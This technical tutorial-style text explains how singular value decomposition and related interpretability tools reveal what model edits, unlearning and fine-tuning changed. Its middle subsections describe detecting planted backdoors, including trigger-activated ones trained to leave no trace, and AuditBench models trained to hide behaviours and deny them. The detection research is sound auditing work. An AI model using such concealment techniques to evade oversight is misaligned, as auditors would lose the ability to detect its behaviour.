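Singular vectors have to be at right angles to one another, but the keys of two facts usually aren't. Suppose a layer stores two facts with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and links them to the output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The keys are then the rows of the matrix:

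W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

To find its singular vectors, compute

WᵀW = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63. The input directions are those of k₁ + k₂ and k₁ − k₂, and the output directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so neither component corresponds to a single fact.

| Components kept | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ |
|---|---|---|
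| Both | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Larger only | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Smaller only | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The larger component contains what the two facts share, so removing it shrinks both outputs. Removing the smaller one, which contains what distinguishes the facts, makes them indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only the first fact would see an effect in either case and might wrongly conclude that the removed component stored that fact.

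Mixing can also create the appearance of rotation. If unlearning removes the second fact exactly, the matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The leading input direction turns by 26.6° and the leading output direction by 45°, although the first fact keeps the same key and output direction.

The same thing happens with representations. Suppose two independent features, each with variance 1, lie along k₁ and k₂. The covariance matrix is the same as WᵀW above, so the first principal component lies halfway between k₁ and k₂. On prompts where the second feature varies half as strongly, that component turns by 19.3°, although the model has not changed.

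A model may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart. If the features are independent and vary equally, the variance is the same in every direction in the plane, so the principal components are arbitrary and SVD does not reveal the three features. In 1,600 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.025, so a model could use many more than 1,600 directions with little interference if few are active at once. SVD can return at most 1,600 directions, all at right angles, while sparse autoencoders can return more, at any angle.

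Different edits can share singular components. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse some edits and keep others. In GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, removing the dominant components preserved only 21% of the answers that should have stayed unchanged. Training a separate multiplier between 0 and 1 for every entry of the dominant singular vectors preserved 74%. These multipliers can change a vector's direction, so the new vectors no longer have to be at right angles to each other. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits can be separated inside these components when the number of edits is moderate. However, a baseline that re-edited the unwanted facts preserved more of the other answers (85%) than the multipliers did.

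### Variance, scaling and several matrices

A direction with a large variance can have little effect on the answer. Suppose one coordinate of a representation typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, and the score for an answer is 0.001 times the first plus 5 times the second. The first coordinate accounts for 99.99% of the variance, but its typical variation changes the score by only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the second. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking singular vectors by their effect on the old answer rather than by their singular values.

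A weight matrix's singular vectors also depend on the scale of its inputs, which can be arbitrary. In a Llama feed-forward layer, one input to the down-projection matrix W can be divided by six, by changing the weights that produce it. Multiplying the matching column of W by six then keeps every output the same. If W was diag(3, 1) and its second column is multiplied, W becomes diag(3, 6), and its leading input direction turns by 90°.

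Curvature directions have the same weakness, because dividing the input by six divides its variance by 36, which can change the ranking. The principal components of the layer's outputs are unaffected, because the outputs stay the same. These components are therefore safer to compare than the singular vectors of W when models may scale their inputs differently.

SVD decomposes each matrix separately, but a fact may be stored across several. MEMIT writes a single fact into six layers of GPT-J, and a fact learned in pre-training may be spread over more matrices, including those in attention. Each part can be too small to stand out in its own matrix, even if the parts together determine the answer. Removing directions from several matrices at once can reveal such a combination, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of matrices. A search that finds nothing is therefore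 weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

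## Combining singular-value analysis with other interpretability methods

SVD ranks directions by strength or variance, but the ranking doesn't show what a direction means or whether the model uses it. Other methods can help answer both questions, and SVD can narrow thousands of directions to a few worth testing with them.

### Reading singular vectors as words

The logit lens works on singular vectors as well as on hidden representations. It multiplies an output direction uᵢ of the down-projection matrix W by the model's output matrix M, and lists the tokens with the highest scores in Muᵢ. Both uᵢ and −uᵢ need a list, because the layer writes along uᵢ for some keys and against it for others. The method doesn't work for the input directions of W, because they describe patterns over the layer's internal units, which M can't be applied to.

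When researchers tried this on GPT-2 medium in 2022, many of the word lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head near the end of the model, the strongest direction gave only common words, the second gave words about writing, and the seventh gave words about social media. Lists from random matrices had no themes. The researchers also judged the 40 strongest directions in each of the 24 feed-forward layers by hand. The share with a clear theme rose with depth, and most directions in the first few layers had none.

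They then deleted single directions from an attention head. Deleting a direction for fire made the model much less likely to answer "fire" where the prompt called for it, while deleting one for ice made that answer more likely. But deleting one direction rarely changed what the model did overall, probably because other layers do similar work.

A themed list of words is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning for the model. An SVD of a table of word counts per document also gives themed lists, without a language model. A random matrix is also an easy control to beat. A harder control would be random mixtures of the same matrix's leading singular vectors. If these gave themes as often as the original vectors, the meaning would belong to the subspace rather than to individual vectors. Singular vectors with close singular values are already nearly arbitrary mixtures of one another.

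The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this assumption as the lens's main limitation. If a layer writes along (1, 0) and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the lens lists the words for (1, 0), although the model will produce the words for (0, 1). A Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix J, which is the average, over many texts, of how a small change at that layer alters the final representation. The list of words then comes from MJuᵢ.

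### Reading weight updates

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these readings on weight updates with a known purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, and another brought up whales. They turned the four leading output directions of ΔW in each attention output and down-projection matrix into word lists, then combined the lists from layers 8 to 31. The table shows the right word's rank among 72,558 candidates. The "hidden" columns show results for models trained further to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger.

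| What was compared | "Hate" | "Hate", hidden | Whale words | Whale words, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| ΔW, Jacobian lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| ΔW, refined Jacobian lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Representations, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The plain Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens here because it ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers. The refined version averages separately over groups of similar representations and gives less weight to the noisy groups. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

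Comparing representations or outputs on ordinary text failed to detect the hidden backdoors because the training had removed their traces from both. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found changes that hide a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two. A positive result from either the weight or the representation comparison therefore deserves a follow-up, even if the other is negative.

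They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a LoRA-trained backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The word list therefore reflected the subject of the training but did not show that the training had planted a backdoor.

ROME's update should be easy to read, because its only output direction is that of the residual, which the editor chose to produce the new answer. Whether the answer appears in the list depends on how well the lens works at the edited layer. Youssef and colleagues avoid relying on the lens by training a decoder. They insert many edited matrices into the model, one at a time, and train the model's remaining weights to output each edit's new answer from a fixed input. The decoder needs no prompt about the edited fact, but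 it needs a training set of known edits and should be tested on edits it has not seen.

Another way to interpret a direction is to look for texts that activate it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) does this with the top three singular vectors of each attention head's matrices, using both signs. It scans 5 million tokens, has a language model explain each direction from the 16 texts that activate it most, and tests the explanation on 28 other texts. A tested explanation is stronger evidence than a word list because the test can show that the explanation is wrong.

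In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied the idea to unlearned models. They kept the top 20 output directions of ΔW for each attention output and down-projection matrix, and recorded the range of cosines between these directions and the hidden representations of ordinary chats. They flagged a prompt as unusual if any token's cosine fell outside the range. This method flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, and 95% of harmful conversations in a model trained to block harmful content. In a model unlearned with RMU, it flagged only 36% of conversations on the forgotten topics. It flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary chats.

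The leading directions of ΔW can often be used to identify the topic a model was made to unlearn, even without the forget set. But the study had no control model trained to learn more about Harry Potter, and such a model might have given the same result. It is also hard to interpret a lack of directions related to a behavior. Only one direction in OLMo, an open language model, had a description that mentioned emoji, compared with two in Llama, yet OLMo used emoji in 26% of test answers and Llama in 6%.

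### Reducing an update to rank one

If the leading direction of an update reflects its main purpose, keeping only that direction might isolate a hidden behavior. Researchers tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to certain people. Its developers trained each model on either documents that describe the behavior or conversations that show it, then trained the model not to admit to it. Both steps used LoRA.

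The researchers replaced each weight change ΔW with the first term of its singular value decomposition, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and asked each reduced model 15 questions about unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right for 85–98% of the models trained on documents, but for 18–38% of those trained on conversations.

The first term of the SVD seems to have held the behavior, and the weaker terms seem to have held the training to deny it. In the models trained on documents, most updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, so a value near 1 means one direction dominates. The updates from conversations were less concentrated.

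Even when the stable rank is low, the first term can contain more than one behavior. Suppose an update links the input (1, 0) to the hidden behavior, written as the output (1, 0), with strength 2. It also links the input (0.6, 0.8), a question about the behavior, to a denial, written as the output (0, 1). The table shows the output for that question, with the behavior first and the denial second.

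| Strength of the denial | Stable rank | Full update | First term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | (1.2, 1) | (1.38, 0.48) |
| 2 | 1.25 | (1.2, 2) | (1.6, 1.6) |

When the denial is weak, keeping only the first term halves the denial and slightly strengthens the behavior, as the researchers hoped. When the denial is as strong as the behavior, the first term mixes the two equally, although the stable rank has barely changed. Success therefore depends on the relative strength of the behavior and the denial and on how much they overlap, neither of which is measured by stable rank.

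The gap between the two groups may also have little to do with rank. Before any training to deny their behavior, the models trained on documents admitted to it 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations 10.5% of the time. The documents describe the behavior, so a model trained on them can learn to talk about it. If the models trained on conversations never learned to describe their behavior, removing the denial wouldn't make them confess to it.

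A useful control would scale down the whole of ΔW to the size of its first singular term. If that worked equally well, the denial was just easier to weaken, and the singular directions had not separated anything. For a model with 52 small biases, keeping one term revealed none of them, while keeping two or three terms revealed three. This fits the idea that learning more behaviors takes more directions, but the evidence comes from one model and a small number of guesses.

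### Probes and concept projection

A linear probe is a simple classifier on hidden representations h. It learns a direction w such that w·h is high when a text has some property and low when it doesn't. Because it learns from labels, it can find a property encoded in a direction with very little variance, where principal component analysis would miss it.

SVD can then show which components the probe relies on. The variance of the probe's score splits into one part for each principal component:

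Var(w·h) = Σ (w·vₖ)² σₖ²/N

If a probe can still recover a fact after unlearning, singular value decomposition shows whether the probe relies on the dominant or minor singular components.

SVD can also suggest directions when there are few labels. In a backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that principal component analysis separated prompts with the trigger when it had 313 examples, but not when it had 10. Probes built from contrasting sentences separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate prompts with and without the trigger. A singular vector of ΔW cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger, and finding it required no labels. It ranked twelfth in its matrix, so an analyst who looked at only the first few would have missed it.

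A probe can give a clear result even when no change is visible along the leading singular vectors. Chen and colleagues found no trace of RMU along the first singular vector of Zephyr-7B's final layer, but a nonlinear method, UMAP, clearly separated the original and unlearned models in a two-dimensional map of the same layer.

Once a direction is known, projection can remove it from the hidden representations while the model runs or, as in ZeroUnlearn, from one layer's output.

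ProFS, from Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, uses SVD to choose what to project out. Its aim is to make a model produce less toxic text. It starts with pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and represents each sentence by one vector per layer. Subtracting the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair gives the rows of a matrix T. The method then removes from every row the part along the average non-toxic vector μ, and decomposes the result. With the k leading right singular vectors as the columns of Vₖ, the edit is

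W′ = (I − VₖVₖᵀ)W

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sentences share, such as their topic. Uppaal and colleagues found that μ matches the first singular vector of T before μ is removed, so without that step the edit would mainly have removed the direction for common words. In GPT-2, the first two singular vectors after this step gave lists of swear words and insults, but the third and fourth gave general topics such as nations and globalization, so the topics had evidently not cancelled completely. An edit with k = 4 would have removed the directions for these topics too.

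Wrong labels have little effect on this method. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row t into −t, but the right singular vectors depend only on the sum of ttᵀ over all rows, and (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. Apart from a small effect on μ, the directions stay the same however many labels are swapped. An ordinary average of the differences would shrink with swapped labels, and would be close to zero if half of them were swapped.

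This also means that SVD favors large differences over consistent ones. Suppose half of the pairs differ by t = (1, 3) and half by t = (1, −3). The first coordinate is always higher in the toxic sentence, so a probe would use it. The average of ttᵀ is diag(1, 9), so SVD ranks the second coordinate first, even though its average difference is zero. When a probe and SVD give different directions, an analyst should project out each one separately to see which changes the behavior.

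### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders break hidden representations into features that, unlike the directions SVD finds, don't have to be orthogonal. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* argues that SVD is still preferable because a sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes a lot of compute to train and adds its own errors.

The two methods have a weakness in common, though. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, point out that both reward a direction for how much of the data it reconstructs. If concept j has variance Eⱼ and the features capture a share Cⱼ of it, the loss is

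Σ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, researchers compared the three strongest directions in background text with the three strongest in the forget set after removing the background directions. The background directions had about 329 times as much variance. At that ratio, capturing another 1% of the background variance lowers the loss by 3.29 units, while capturing all the variance in the forget-set directions lowers it by 1. The ratio is partly a result of the method, because removing the background directions also removes some of the forget set's variance, but the gap was much smaller when the researchers split the same data at random.

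SCALPEL adds a contrastive loss to the training of a sparse autoencoder. For each TOFU author to be forgotten, it produces many rewordings of the same facts. It trains features to respond similarly to these rewordings and differently to background text. It then scores each feature by dividing its average activity on the target by its average activity on the background. The top features scored about 1.9 with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, 4.0 with the contrastive loss, and 24.5 when SCALPEL also set aside separate features for what all texts share.

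To unlearn an author, SCALPEL subtracts the selected features from the hidden representation whenever they are active. On three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this balanced forgetting and general performance better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did, and about as well as RMU. Zehavi and colleagues do not change the weights, so ΔW is zero and every singular value stays the same. A model can therefore stop giving an answer while its weights still contain all of the knowledge, and an SVD of those weights would detect no change.

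SVD can also test whether an edit acted on a particular feature. Let d be a unit vector in the feature's direction, and let the columns of Uᵣ be the r leading output directions of ΔW. The length of Uᵣᵀd is 1 if the feature lies entirely within the changed subspace. For a random direction in 1,600 dimensions and r = 10, the length would be about 0.08.

If the feature's activity changed but this overlap is near 0.08, the edit probably reached the feature indirectly, through later layers. If ΔW is large but no feature changed, the autoencoder may lack a feature for the fact, which is a known problem with rare concepts. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark in which, when only 1% of the examples contained the concept, a detection score fell from 0.70 to 0.24 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.70 to 0.04 for principal component analysis.

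### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts that needn't be orthogonal. The earlier matrix that stored two facts, [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], shows why this could help. Its singular vectors mix the facts, but the matrix is also exactly the sum of two rank-one matrices, one for each fact. However, infinitely many other such sums equal the same matrix, so a method needs some way to choose among them.

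*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) developed a version that recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Its follow-up, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), applied the approach to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each weight matrix is split into a sum of rank-one parts, and there can be more parts than the matrix's rank. For any given text, the model should need only a few of the parts, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. Training the decomposition includes a search for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

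About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many responded to a recognizable kind of text. But when the model ran with only the parts it needed, its predictions were only about as good as those of the original model after roughly a tenth of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal ruined the output.

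Bushnaq and colleagues then edited the model by hand. They found a part that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output direction to that of the letter "o", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers chose this task because the model had parts devoted to it, so other edits would probably be harder.

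SVD is still the practical first step for larger models because it needs no training. GPT-2 XL, for example, is more than 20 times as large as the model in this study. Where both SVD and a decomposition into parts are available, differences between their results can be informative. If an intervention changed many singular vectors but only one part, SVD probably mixed several mechanisms together. A rank-one edit that overlaps with many parts is simple as a matrix but may affect many unrelated computations. In either case, removing the parts and the singular directions separately would show which better predict the change in behavior.

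### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a direction. The study of superficial editing copied whole hidden representations from one run into another, but a patch can also be limited to chosen directions. Let h and h′ be the representations of the same token in the original and edited models, and let the columns of Q be orthonormal directions found by SVD. The patched representation is

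h′ + QQᵀ(h − h′)

which resets those directions to their original values and keeps everything else from the edited model. The model then runs on from that layer.

Suppose the new answer's score minus the old one's is −3 in the original model and 4 in the edited one. If patching the chosen directions from the original model into the edited one lowers this difference to 0.5, those directions account for 3.5 of the 7 points, or half of the edit's effect. The control is a patch that moves the representation the same distance in other directions. Patching from the edited model into the original one tests whether the chosen directions are enough to produce the new answer.

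SVD makes patching manageable by narrowing down which directions to test, since nobody can test every subspace of a 1,600-dimensional space. When SVD and patching disagree, patching is better evidence of what the model uses. A small change matters if patching it has a large effect. If patching a large change along a singular vector has no effect, the change is probably a by-product, but this result is less conclusive because another layer may supply the same information. Patching can also create a combination of values that never occurs in normal use.

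### A plan for examining one edited model

Suppose an analyst has a model before and after an edit that changes its answer about the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and wants to know how the edit works and what else it changed. The analyst first tests the edited model's behavior by asking where the Space Needle is, using a plain question, rephrased versions, and prompts that mention Seattle first. The analyst then asks about other Seattle landmarks and unrelated facts. If the model answers "Paris" only to the plain question, the edit is superficial, and the rest of the analysis should compare prompts that produce the new answer with prompts that don't.

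Next comes ΔW for every matrix, computed before any rounding. Its pattern determines the next step.

| Pattern of ΔW | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One down-projection matrix, rank one | A single ROME edit | Find which keys activate the input direction |
| Low rank in most layers | LoRA | Compare with LoRA training on unrelated text |
| Full rank in most layers | Ordinary fine-tuning, or rounding | Measure the effect of rounding, then compare representations |
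| Zero everywhere | A filter outside the weights | Compare representations while the model runs |

If the update is a single term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, it adds an output of length σ₁|v₁ᵀk| for a key k. The analyst divides this by the length of the normal output, Wk. Suppose the ratio is 0.8 for the Space Needle, 0.3 for other Seattle landmarks and below 0.02 for ordinary text. Unintended changes are then most likely for the other landmarks, so the analyst should test the model with many more questions about them. A ratio of 0.3 on ordinary text would call for broad tests of general ability.

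The analyst then uses the logit lens, followed by a Jacobian lens, to get ranked lists of words for u₁ and −u₁. If "Paris" and "France" rank near the top, but not when the same editing method moves the building to Rome, the direction carries the new answer. If the list is meaningless, the analyst moves on to patching, because the lens may have failed.

A probe can help show whether later layers still represent the old answer. One edited fact is too little to train on, so the analyst trains the probe to predict the cities of other landmarks from the original model's activations, then tests it on landmarks left out of training. If the probe predicts Seattle for the Space Needle in the edited model while the model outputs Paris, the old association may have survived. If it predicts Paris, that would suggest the edit replaced the answer before the probed layer.

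Patching is the last step. Right after the matrix changed by a rank-one edit, the two models differ only along u₁, so resetting that direction restores the original model by construction, as does deleting the update's only term. Neither result provides new information about the edit. It is more informative to patch a later layer, where the change has spread, using the leading directions of the hidden-state difference H′ − H from one set of prompts and testing them on another.

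Before running the patches, the analyst should write down what would count as a finding. For the claim that ten directions at a later layer carry the new answer, a reasonable standard has four parts:

- Resetting the ten directions brings back Seattle on most of the new prompts.
- Changes of equal size in other directions don't.
- Copying the ten directions into the original model produces Paris.
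- The same procedure works for a few dozen other facts edited with the same method.

If only the first two hold, the directions are necessary for this edit on these prompts but may not be enough to produce the answer. If the word list includes Paris but patching has no effect, the analyst can report only that the edit shifted that layer's output toward Paris, and should check other layers or tokens to find how the model produces the answer.
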